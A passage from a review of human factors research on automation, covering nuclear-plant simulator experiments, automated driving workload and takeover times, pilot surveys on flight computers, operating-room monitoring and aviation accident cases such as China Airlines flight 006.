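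One of these tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any measure. Another, with airline pilots in a full simulator, found a clear benefit to routine performance. The remaining two recruited military personnel, some working outside their speciality and others on a futuristic task that only partly matched their experience. One of these two found worse routine performance with more automation, and the other found no difference. The average tau for routine performance in the four experiments is only about 0.05, compared with 0.66 in the twelve experiments with students that measured it.

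This is a reason for caution about the routine benefit, which everybody had taken to be the safest part of the theory. It reveals much less about failures, because only the experiment with controllers has a score for performance after a failure. The experiment with pilots probably supports the trade-off more than the table suggests. The meta-analysis cites it as an example of better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails, yet the experiment has no failure score. This is probably because the meta-analysis scored only complete breakdowns, in which people had to take over the whole task, and left out cases where the automation kept running and gave wrong information.

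Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported their own experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves with the help of a computerised procedure system, which had a manual version and three degrees of automation. Every crew worked with all four versions, and there were eight crews in each condition.

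Each scenario began with about half an hour of routine testing, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves followed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The right response was to close a separate block valve. The experimenters then added a disturbance somewhere else in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both brought the relief system back into use, and because the relief valve was stuck open, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

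More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the stuck valve, or significantly change their workload. Their measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the trade-off predicts that it should fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

### The reply

Wickens and colleagues objected that the fault was in the plant and not in the procedure system, which neither broke down nor gave bad advice. They thought it quite plausible that a system that helps crews manage faults would do no harm, and might even help, as long as it kept working. To test the trade-off, the experimenters should have switched the procedure system off or made it recommend a wrong step.

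Jamieson and his colleague answered that the stuck valve kept the conditions for the next step of the procedure from being met, so the automation could not continue. To the crew, an automatic procedure that stops partway may look much like one that has failed. Two of the critics had also taken a broad view of automation failure in their own 2017 article, where they included circumstances that the automation was not designed for.

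I would not settle this dispute by definition, but it matters less if the question is about unexpected events in general. A fault in the plant is one of the most common worries of automation's critics. On that broader question, the experiment is useful evidence that more automation need not make a trained crew busier or slower when something goes wrong.

The result for awareness is weaker. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. They also thought the ratings partly tested general knowledge of the plant.

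The ratings did test more than textbook knowledge, because they concerned a valve failure that the crews had just been dealing with. The experimenters replied that nobody has properly validated any awareness measure for process control, and that the meta-analysis also used indirect measures. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the crews knew the current state of the plant, so the rise in scores is poor evidence that automation improved awareness in Endsley's sense.

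With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The experimenters later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A smaller effect could still have gone undetected, but a large one is less likely.

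Wickens and colleagues also criticized the experiment for not measuring routine performance. Without that measurement, it cannot show whether automation helped these crews in normal operation, so it cannot test the whole trade-off. It can still test the concern that more automation makes a fault harder to handle.

The crews' opinions fitted the trade-off better than their performance did, because they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the question directly. The experimenters replied that the crews might have given these ratings because they were unfamiliar with the new system or disliked automation in general. Another possibility is that the crews noticed a real difficulty and made up for it, in which case a harder fault might have exposed it. The experiment cannot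 distinguish between these explanations.

Another problem is that the fault was not equally surprising each time. Every crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four scenarios, though a different valve each time. The experimenters say the solution was far from obvious and some crews never found it. Even so, a crew that has already seen one valve stick will probably watch the others more closely. Randomising the order stops this from favouring one degree of automation, but it does not make the later faults unexpected.

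### What counts as an automation failure

In 2024 the two nuclear researchers proposed a classification of automation failures, and a journal published 15 commentaries on it. They distinguished three main kinds:

- In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself stops working, for example because it loses power or has a programming error.
- In a systemic failure, the automation runs into trouble because of the things it is connected to. A faulty sensor may feed it wrong data, or it may hide a broken component by compensating for it.
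- In an interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people using it. The automation may change mode without making this clear, or give misleading advice.

The operator's workload could depend heavily on the kind of failure. When a display goes blank, the operator knows that something has failed. When a sensor is wrong and the automation acts on it, the operator may first have to work out which of several plausible readings to believe. Questioning the automation took 15% of capacity in the earlier invented example, but it could take almost none in the first case and a very large share in the second. An average over both cases would not describe either well.

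Experimenters have mostly studied sudden losses of function that participants have no way to explain. Kanaan and Donmez, who reviewed 164 studies of automated driving for the exchange of commentaries, found only two that used a systemic failure. None of the commentaries argued that the failures usually studied are representative of real work. Several critics objected that the classification's categories overlap, or that it does not show how operators would respond differently to each kind of failure. The researchers who proposed it accepted that they had not yet tested for such differences.

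In the exchange, Endsley again criticized the nuclear experiment, including its small sample and its measure of awareness. The experimenters answered that the trade-off is predicted to occur universally, so its supporters cannot defend it by listing other factors that might have hidden the effect. They asked for evidence from realistic settings or a more limited theory. That demand seems reasonable, but the experimenters also need more evidence, because one kind of fault in one simulator is not enough to show that the trade-off is absent from complex work.

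Failures are also more common in experiments than in real work. Participants usually see several in a session, arranged at random, so they cannot learn which circumstances cause trouble. Merlo and colleagues found that people get better at detecting failures after the first one. Professionals may go for months without a failure, which should make them less ready for one. But they often learn when a system is likely to fail and can watch it more closely at those times. Laboratory results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well professionals handle failures.

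Researchers are now varying the failures more. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) concerns how the reliability of less extensive automation affects whether people detect a failure of more extensive automation in simulated air traffic control. The nuclear researchers have begun simulator experiments on systemic failures, and plan to find out whether these failures cause crews real difficulty before testing remedies. If they also measure spare capacity minute by minute after the failure, they could fill the gap that the 18 earlier experiments left.

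## Drivers who monitor automation and take back control

Researchers can test drivers in much larger numbers than plant operators or air traffic controllers, because almost anyone with a licence can take part. Manufacturers already sell cars that steer themselves, so experiments can happen on real roads as well as in simulators. A return to manual control is also easy to time, because the car sounds an alert and the driver then brakes or steers. However, most drivers have had no training in supervising automation, so their results may not apply to professionals.

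The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels of driving automation, and two matter most here. With partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in whenever necessary. With conditional automation (level 3), the driver may look away and do something else until the car signals them to take over. Driverless fleets with remote staff are a separate case.

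Partial automation therefore takes away the steering and leaves the monitoring. Whether that reduces workload depends on how much effort monitoring takes.

### Does partial automation reduce workload?

Early evidence suggested that automation saved drivers a lot of effort. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) combined drivers' ratings from 32 studies. Rated workload averaged 43.5% of the maximum in manual driving and 38.6% with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. It averaged 22.7% in highly automated driving.

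That last figure is hard to apply to partial automation because De Winter and colleagues counted a car as highly automated if it controlled both steering and speed, whether or not the driver had to keep watching. The size of the reduction in workload also depends heavily on one team's results. Eight of the experiments collected ratings for all three kinds of driving, and six of those were simulator experiments by Young and Stanton. In their six, rated workload fell from an average of 61% in manual driving to 15% in highly automated driving. In the other two, it fell from 43% to 31% and from 25% to 18%.

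Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), covers only partial automation. It includes 41 studies with 1,482 participants; 19 of the studies were on real roads and 22 were in simulators. The table shows how partial automation compared with manual driving. Each figure is the average difference divided by the spread of the scores, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. A positive figure means the measure was higher with automation.

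| Outcome | Difference with partial automation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures together | −0.04 | No |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | −0.23 | No (p = 0.09) |
| Workload, bodily measures such as heart rate | +0.03 | No |
| Workload, behavioural measures | +0.13 | Yes |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | +0.51 | Yes |
| Doing side tasks | +0.28 | Yes |

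Vasta and Biondi conclude that the two kinds of driving probably impose similar workloads. The overall average supports this less than it appears to, because ratings and behavioural measures show opposite effects that partly cancel out.

Earlier studies conflicted partly because they used different measures and partly because only some gave drivers a side task. In the five studies that gave drivers a side task both with and without automation, rated workload was clearly lower with automation, by 0.58. In the twelve without a side task, the difference was only 0.06. This makes sense, because not having to steer helps most when a driver has something else to do.

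Experience and time may matter too. In a road experiment by Stapel and colleagues, only drivers who were used to automation rated it as less work than manual driving. Saxby and colleagues found a difference in ratings after 50 minutes but not after 10 or 30. Chance may also explain some of the conflict, since one of the studies that found higher workload with automation had only eight drivers.

### How monitoring can feel easy and still cost attention

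Nearly all the behavioural measures came from a secondary task in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. In Stapel's study, drivers responded more slowly when the car was driving itself, even though the experienced drivers had rated automated driving as less work. Figalová and colleagues recorded brain activity in 30 drivers on real roads while playing them identical sounds with an occasional different one. The drivers rated driving with and without automation as about equally demanding, but their brains responded less strongly to the sounds when the automation was on. A simulator experiment by Solís-Marcos and colleagues found the same weaker response in drivers who had rated the automation as less mentally demanding.

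A driver can easily notice not having to steer or brake, and will probably report it as less work. Being slightly slower to respond to a sound is much harder to notice, so a driver can rate their workload sincerely without reporting a loss of attention.

It is less clear where the attention goes. Supervising the car may use it up, or the driver may be less engaged, as underload theory predicts. Slower responses fit both explanations, so Vasta and Biondi advise against relying on this test alone. They also point out that only two of the eight studies using behavioural measures individually found a significant difference.

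In 12 studies covered by the 2014 review, drivers did tasks on a screen in the car at their own pace. They completed 12% more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161% more in highly automated driving. These results show that automation frees the eyes, but they may exaggerate how much mental capacity it frees. A driver who is steering has to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds, so cannot read a screen for long. Automation removes that restriction even if supervising the car takes just as much thought. In the few experiments with tasks that did not need the eyes, such as a guessing game, automation made no significant difference.

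In the 2025 meta-analysis, drivers used that freedom to look less at the road and mirrors and more at the instrument panel and other things. This is its best-supported result. The effect was medium-sized, did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

The result for side tasks is less certain. The increase was large in three simulator samples (0.76) but small and not significant in seven road samples (0.11). Researchers often sat in the car during the road studies or restricted phone use, so these studies may understate how often drivers do side tasks when alone. Noble and colleagues recorded 19 drivers for up to a year and found no overall increase in side tasks, but the drivers were more likely to browse on their phones when the automation was on.

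Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload, so when driving becomes too easy they find something else to do. That would explain why workload could stay about the same while attention to the road falls. This remains a hypothesis, because they inferred it from separate averages and did not test whether the drivers whose workload fell were the ones who looked away.

Drivers' awareness also depends on what they do with the freed capacity. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 people followed a military convoy in a real vehicle and looked for objects such as barrels and cones. They found 47% of the objects when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove it. In a simulator experiment, drivers had visual side tasks, and sheep or police cars sometimes appeared suddenly at the roadside. On average, 63% of drivers spotted them with automation, compared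 with 77% in manual driving. That experiment seems to have had very few participants, but both results make sense if automation frees attention without determining where drivers direct it.

### From the alert to the first action

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone while a car with conditional automation travels at 100 km/h. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and sounds an alert seven seconds before they would collide. These seven seconds are the time budget. The table gives one possible sequence, with invented times.

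| Time after the alert | What the driver does | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Hears the alert | 194 m |
| 0.7 seconds | Looks up at the road | 175 m |
| 1.5 seconds | Puts down the phone and takes the wheel | 153 m |
| 2.2 seconds | Understands that the vehicle ahead is not moving | 133 m |
| 2.5 seconds | Decides to brake instead of changing lanes | 125 m |
| 2.7 seconds | Starts to brake | 119 m |

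The steps can overlap. Drivers can reach for the wheel while looking up, or brake before they understand what is happening. Takeover time usually means the time from the alert, or from the hazard appearing if there is no alert, to the driver's first action, so a fast takeover does not prove that the driver has regained awareness.

The 2.7 seconds in the example is close to the overall mean of 2.72 seconds in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average times in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The next table shows how much some of these conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

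| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 seconds |
| Visual side task with the hands free, compared with no side task | +0.29 seconds |
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| Alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 seconds |
| Sound alert, compared with a visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The last figure comes from only a handful of studies. In a model that accounted for several conditions at once, holding a device and doing a visual task each delayed takeovers. Tasks that involved listening or hard thinking made no significant difference. Drivers with partial automation took over sooner than those with higher levels, as expected, since they were already supposed to be watching.

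Drivers given a longer time budget take longer to act, but this is not necessarily a bad sign. A driver with 15 seconds has no reason to brake after two and may use the time to check the mirrors. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, not quality, as two members of the team, Martens and Zhang (2020), pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, nevertheless credits it with showing that longer budgets also improve takeover performance. For evidence on quality, Zhang and colleagues cite an older review of eleven studies, which found better takeovers with longer budgets and concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

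Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. If 98 of 100 drivers act after 2.5 seconds and the other two after 12.5 seconds, the average is still only 2.7 seconds. But if they had seven seconds to respond, those two would hit the stationary vehicle before touching the brake. Martens and Zhang likewise warn that some drivers could take much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from these outliers.

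Practice helps drivers take over faster, just as it helped in the experiments on automation failure, so an average over repeated takeovers probably underestimates how long a first, unexpected one takes. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers may behave differently when they know that any collision would be simulated.

### Handling the hazard

A driver who has started to brake still has to deal with the hazard. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, studied this later part of the takeover with 38 drivers in a simulator. Each driver faced two kinds of hazard: a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, and a crashed or stopped vehicle that blocked the left lane. A spoken message told the driver to take control.

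Drivers met each hazard three times. Before the alert, they had no side task, had a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

With no side task, drivers got clear of the pedestrian about 15.1 seconds after their first action, compared with 8.6 seconds for the crash. They also braked harder for the pedestrian and varied their speed more. The side tasks changed these times by less than a second, which was not significant. Azimi and colleagues think the pedestrian was harder to deal with because drivers had to keep watching to see what the person would do before settling on a response.

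The longer times for the pedestrian do not necessarily mean that drivers responded worse. Timing stopped when the driver came to a halt, changed lanes or passed the hazard, and braking to a halt for a pedestrian may take longer than steering around a parked obstacle. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier in the experiment, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the crash, a problem that Azimi and colleagues acknowledge.

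The experiment is also weak evidence that side tasks are harmless. Its main timing measure starts at the driver's first action, so it leaves out any delay between the alert and that action. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device lengthens this delay. Neither side task occupied the eyes or hands. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, too slowly to pick up brief differences in braking.

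### Takeover performance and workload

Takeover performance (how quickly and how well the driver acts) does not reliably indicate workload during the takeover. A driver who brakes in time may be barely coping. Drivers can also fail without working hard because they never notice the hazard, like the operators who missed an automation failure. Takeover times therefore cannot show whether taking over overloads people, even when they come from many studies.

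Azimi and colleagues measured both how drivers took over and how demanding they found it. After each takeover, the car came to a safe stop and the driver filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. Drivers braked longer and harder for the pedestrian than for the crash, but did not rate it as significantly more work. The memory task did not change how long the takeover lasted, but drivers rated the scenario as less demanding after doing it. With the pedestrian, average mental demand was about 2.7 after the memory task and 3.9 with no side task.

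Azimi and colleagues offer two explanations for the odd finding that extra work made the scenario feel easier. Waiting for a rare event with nothing else to do may be demanding in itself, which fits the research on vigilance. Alternatively, drivers may have neglected the memory task to watch the road. The ratings can't separate these explanations or cleanly measure workload during the takeover, because they cover the whole scenario, including the automated drive before the alert.

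Azimi and colleagues also cite as support drivers' skin responses, small changes in sweating that usually increase with stress or effort. Drivers had fewer of these responses with a side task, but the number per minute did not differ significantly. Shorter recordings with a side task could explain this pattern, so the support is weak.

The experiment also cannot show whether automation made the hazards more demanding, because it had no comparison group driving by hand when they appeared.

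Azimi and colleagues found that side tasks made the scenario feel easier but did not clearly improve the takeover. They still suggest that future cars might give drivers a light, structured task during automated driving instead of forbidding all side tasks. That seems premature given these results, and because drivers left to choose their own task may well pick up a phone.

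## What working operators report and what observers see

Experiments on automation usually last a few hours. Working pilots, controllers and anaesthetists use the same systems for years, and learn which parts of the job those systems make easier or harder. Researchers can interview them or watch them at work, but can't randomly assign who gets the automation, so differences between groups have more possible explanations than in a simulator.

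### Pilots who disagreed about the same aircraft

Wiener introduced the term "clumsy automation" in a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757's flight computer can guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until it has landed and slowed down. It was the first automated airliner most of the pilots had flown. Wiener asked them to compare it with their previous aircraft and to rate their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. They were enthusiastic about the aircraft but divided over workload.

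The disagreement was especially clear on the statement that automation does not reduce total workload because there is more to monitor. *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, reports that Wiener's pilots split almost evenly between agreeing and disagreeing.

The statement's wording may explain part of this split. Pilots had to give a single judgement about total workload, so one thinking of the cruise might disagree and one thinking of the approach might agree, even if their flights were equally demanding. The statement also gave monitoring as the reason for the workload, so a pilot who found the automation hard work because of the typing had no obvious answer. Wiener's summary in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* was that workload may go up or down, and that crews have less time to look outside near an airport.

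In autumn 1998, Hutchins and his co-authors put 15 of the 36 statements to pilots at another large US airline who flew the 757 or the 767, which have nearly identical cockpits. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and got back 562 usable ones. The table gives the average rating for some of the statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

| Statement (shortened) | Average rating in 1998 | Compared with Wiener's pilots |
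|---|---|---|
| Automation frees me to manage the flight | 3.79 | More agreement |
| Automation helps me stay ahead of the aircraft | 3.51 | More agreement |
| The automation still surprises me | 3.37 | Slightly less agreement |
| Setting up the automation can take longer than flying by hand | 3.17 | More agreement |
| Automation does not reduce total workload | 2.69 | Less agreement |

The later pilots were more convinced that automation saved work overall, but also more likely to say that setting it up could take longer than flying by hand. These opinions are compatible if the saving and the extra work come at different times. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that traffic had become denser over the decade, so pilots had to reprogram the computer more often in flight. They also mention that the two airlines may have had different policies. The average of 3.17 is close to neutral because the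 pilots again split into two groups, with few of them indifferent.

First officers were more confident than captains that automation reduced workload. Captains have many duties that automation does not affect, so the same reduction is a smaller share of their work.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were also more positive about workload, while those with more total flying hours were less positive. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that experience with automation makes pilots more comfortable with it. The same correlation could also arise if pilots who disliked automation moved to other aircraft. The effect may be small, too. With about 550 pilots, a correlation as small as 0.11 would be statistically significant on the test they used, but would account for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

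Questionnaires are worst at detecting what people fail to notice. On average, these pilots agreed that they always knew which mode the autopilot was in, and those who agreed more strongly tended to report fewer surprises. But a pilot who misreads the mode and never finds out will report good knowledge and no surprises. When asked whether they always checked the display that shows the mode, some pilots admitted that they didn't and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Others may have given the answer they thought was expected.

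Opinions of automation can also depend on the employer. For *Transition to Glass*, Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) questioned pilots at Continental Airlines on their first day of training for the 757, three or four months after training, and after about a year of flying it. They began with 147 pilots and ended with 99. The pilots were initially much more positive about automation than those in earlier field studies. Wiener and colleagues attribute this partly to automation's better reputation by then, and partly to high morale at an airline recovering from bankruptcies and strikes and to two popular managers. Even so, the pilots worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside.

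All these surveys depend on pilots' general impressions of automation, but crews can also rate a particular flight. When airline pilots flew a simulated mission in either a traditional DC-9 or its automated successor, the MD-88, the DC-9 crews rated their workload lower than the MD-88 crews. The differences in performance were generally small but favoured the DC-9. A pilot can therefore prefer an automated aircraft and believe that it saves work without having an easier flight in it.

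### Why late route changes became the standard example

Surveys are more informative when they ask about each part of a flight separately. In one, 46 United Airlines pilots compared their workload with and without a flight computer in six phases of flight. On average, they said the computer reduced their workload in every phase except ground operations, when they had to enter the route. The reduction was largest in the cruise. But one pilot said that near the airport, the computer lowered workload if the crew had programmed it ahead of time and raised it if there were last-minute changes. Another complained that the computer saved work in the cruise, when there was plenty of time anyway, and added work on departure and arrival.

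Late changes are common enough to matter. These pilots' estimates centred on at least one change to the cleared route in 20–30% of arrivals and departures. An average for the whole phase can easily hide the extra work. Suppose that the computer takes 10 points off the workload of an ordinary arrival and adds 25 points to an arrival with a late change. If one arrival in four has a late change, the average effect is

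(3 × −10 + 1 × 25) ÷ 4 = −1.25 points.

Pilots could then truthfully report that the computer slightly reduces their workload on arrival, even though it makes a quarter of arrivals much harder.

A late change of runway or route illustrates clumsy automation well because the same computer both saves work and adds it. Pilots already know how to fly to a different runway, so much of the added work comes from translating the instruction into a form the computer can use. They also have to look down at a keyboard when they most need to look outside.

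This case is easier than many faults, however, because the pilots know that something has changed and what they are supposed to do about it, so they don't have to diagnose anything. It is therefore good evidence that automation can move work to a busy time, but little evidence of how hard it is to work out why an automated system has gone wrong.

Wiener and colleagues reproduce an incident report showing how this extra work can affect awareness. A pilot was flying to Cleveland under an instructor's supervision when a controller told them to cross a point at 24,000 feet. They discussed how best to enter this into the computer. The pilot started the descent, accidentally setting the target altitude to 10,000 feet, and then both looked down to program the rest of the descent. When a controller asked for their altitude, they looked up, saw they were passing 22,000 feet, and levelled off at 21,000.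 The weather was clear and apparently no other aircraft was in the way.

Programming the descent occupied both of the people who could have noticed the wrong altitude setting, although it did not cause the error. The pilot concluded that crews should fly the aircraft first. Wiener and colleagues chose reports like this one for their interest, so the report shows that such a mistake can happen but not how often.

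Airlines and pilots have adapted to the problem. United banned crews from reprogramming the computer below 10,000 feet, and Delta recommended something similar. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which nine captains and nine first officers chose their level of automation partly by how much time they had. Pilots who let the computer manage altitude and speed need time to enter the figures, and to enter them again if the weather or air traffic control changes the plan. With less automation, the computer still steers from one point to the next, but the pilot has more responsibility for altitude and speed.

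The workload pilots report depends on the rules they work under as well as on the machine. Crews who are not allowed to reprogram the computer at low altitude will rarely report that doing so overloaded them. They have to fly more of the approach themselves instead, which may be hard in a different way if they are out of practice.

### A new monitor in the operating theatre

Observers can record extra work as it happens, without relying on what people remember or are willing to admit. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, did this when a new computerised patient-monitoring system came into use in heart surgery. They observed how physicians used it during 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine.

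The physicians had several problems with the new system. It created mental and physical work that tended to come when the operation was already demanding. Cook and Woods call this the characteristic pattern of clumsy automation.

The physicians adapted the computer to the job and adapted their own behaviour to the computer. Cook and Woods call the first system tailoring and the second task tailoring. As an invented example, suppose that a monitor shows its readings in windows, and that opening one window covers another. In a quiet period, an anaesthetist can bring back a covered reading in a few seconds. While the team is disconnecting the patient from the heart-lung machine, the anaesthetist needs several readings at once and also has to give drugs and talk to the surgeon. The anaesthetist could choose one layout before the operation and leave it unchanged, which would be system tailoring,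 and could also take a measurement before things get busy, which would be task tailoring.

Either solution would reduce the load at the worst moment, but the fixed layout gives up the flexibility that may have been the reason for buying the monitor, and an early measurement may be out of date by the time it is needed. An observer who first visited a year later would probably see a smooth routine and might conclude that the monitor had never caused any trouble. Someone who counted only the problems would also miss the work done to avoid them.

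It therefore makes sense to observe people while a system is new, but it is then harder to tell whether the extra work comes from the system or from inexperience with it. The physicians were still learning how this device behaved, so some of the burden may have disappeared with practice even if nobody changed the device or the routine. Observing the physicians again months later would help separate the two causes, as long as the observers also asked them about any workarounds they had adopted.

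Linking extra work to busy periods also risks circular reasoning. If observers judge how demanding a moment is by how busy people look, a device that makes people busy will always seem to add work at demanding moments. For a fair comparison, observers would identify the demanding stages in advance from what the surgery requires, then count how much of the work with the device falls in each. Woods also had an interest in the result, since he went on to develop the theory of clumsy automation with Patterson.

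Observing 22 operations reveals little about rare faults. If a monitor failed in one operation out of 500, the observers would have only about a 4% chance of seeing it fail. Observers can readily find burdens that recur every day, but these often come from a device that is working as designed, so they are weak evidence about what happens when it breaks down.

### Controllers also make mistakes in light traffic

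Heavy load does not appear to be the main cause of air traffic controllers' errors in the field data collected by the National Research Council. Stager and colleagues studied operational errors in Canada and found that they were associated with low to moderate workload and a moderate pace of work. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board reviewed 217 incidents out of 437 and attributed 60% of the system errors to controllers' lapses in planning, judgement or attention. Most of the operational errors occurred when traffic was not complex. Rodgers found similar results for controllers in the United States.

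The National Research Council suggests that the strain of keeping watch may contribute to errors in light traffic, and that controllers may keep errors down in heavy traffic by limiting their workload. It also warns against concluding that heavy traffic is safe just because nobody has demonstrated a link with errors. It takes the cautious view that both very light and very heavy traffic can harm performance.

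Controllers may also make more errors in light traffic simply because they spend more time working in it. Comparing the risks requires dividing the number of errors by some measure of opportunity, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose controllers make 60 errors in 800 hours of light traffic, handling six aircraft at a time, and 40 errors in 200 hours of heavy traffic, handling fifteen at a time.

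| Errors per 1,000 | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 75 | 200 |
| Hours of handling one aircraft | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Hours of keeping one pair of aircraft apart | 5.0 | 1.9 |

In this example, an hour of heavy traffic is nearly three times as risky as an hour of light traffic. But the risk to each aircraft is about the same, and the risk to each pair of aircraft is more than twice as high in light traffic. Pairs matter because a loss of separation involves at least two aircraft. Six aircraft make 15 pairs and fifteen aircraft make 105, although the two aircraft in many of those pairs will never come near each other.

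A manager deciding how many controllers to put on shift would want the error rate per hour, while a researcher studying whether controllers pay less attention in light traffic needs something closer to the rate per pair of aircraft. The finding that most errors happen in light or moderate traffic doesn't by itself give either rate. It does show that reducing the number of aircraft will not eliminate errors, and that a safety programme focused only on peak traffic would miss many of them.

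The number of aircraft is also a crude measure of how hard a controller's job is at a particular moment. In another chapter of *Flight to the Future*, the National Research Council says that how much attention an event needs depends on how often it occurs, how complex and familiar it is, and whether the controller expects it. An observer can count events and perhaps judge their complexity, but how familiar or expected they are depends on the controller.

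When a pilot unexpectedly reads an instruction back wrongly, the controller has to listen carefully to catch the mistake but can correct it with little effort. An aircraft that breaks down on an active runway is much harder to deal with, because the controller may have to devise a solution immediately. A request to avoid bad weather in crowded airspace may be just as complex, but a controller who saw it coming can work out part of the answer beforehand. Even an experienced controller may struggle after moving to a new sector, where a problem that was routine in the old one can require fresh thinking.

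Periods of light traffic can therefore include very demanding moments. If a controller makes an error during one of them, a record that gives only the number of aircraft will make it look as if the controller had little to do. The record could look the same if the controller's attention had drifted. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know what the controller was working on and what they expected to happen next.

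Observers have the same difficulty when they measure workload by visible activity. In a study of 65 sectors at seven US control centres, Bruce and colleagues found that controllers spoke and used their equipment more when traffic was more complex. Such activity is better evidence of workload than a count of aircraft, but controllers' own reports can add to it. Jorna found that controllers who spent more than half their time talking to pilots said it disturbed their awareness of the traffic. Counting radio calls would have recorded the extra work but not this effect.

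Controllers also report that automatic handoffs between sectors have reduced workload for both them and pilots, according to the National Research Council. The council expects automatic updating of aircraft arrival times to save effort too, but cites psychologist David Hopkin's concern that updating the times by hand helps controllers remember them. If he is right, controllers would correctly report less work but might not notice that they remembered less until the updates stopped and they needed the times.

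## What accident and incident reports show

Accident reports describe the rare events that experiments simulate and that observers of routine work hardly ever see. Investigators can often establish to the second what an aircraft did and what its crew said, but they have to infer the crew's workload and awareness from recordings, interviews and research because nobody measured them. The five cases below differ in how much automation was involved and in what information it gave the people in charge.

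### An engine failure behind a steady autopilot

In February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot steered against the pull until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. The dive severely damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived.

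The crew had to restart an engine, correct a falling airspeed and keep the aircraft level. They knew about the first two tasks, but nobody was closely watching whether the aircraft stayed level, because the autopilot seemed to be handling that. In its 1986 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

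Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault, but in *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that the problem was too little feedback from the autopilot to the crew, not automation itself.

He asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates silently. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more and wonder aloud why, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

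A fuel leak that a crew reported to NASA in 1987 supports this. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping although he was feeding the engines from another. He did not know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll, because it was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance, so the crew did not notice it until the second officer's report led them to investigate.

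Norman's other case, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The aircraft crashed after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but the captain rarely replied to anyone. He was also president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. United Airlines had earlier had captains pretend to be incapacitated during simulator approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise what had happened.

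These cases show that an operator can be out of the loop without automation. They also weaken the thought experiment, which relies on a talkative first officer, because people can be as silent as an autopilot. Norman has therefore not ruled out that automation makes hidden faults more likely. His diagnosis still fits flight 006 well. The crew already knew that an engine had failed, but a warning that the autopilot was nearing the limit of its control might have prevented the dive.

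Norman thought designers left out such feedback because the automation works without it. He said a competent programmer could easily make an autopilot report one particular kind of unusual correction, but that it was hard to cover unforeseen problems without irritating the crew with constant comments. He gave a separate alarm for every instrument as an example of what to avoid.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

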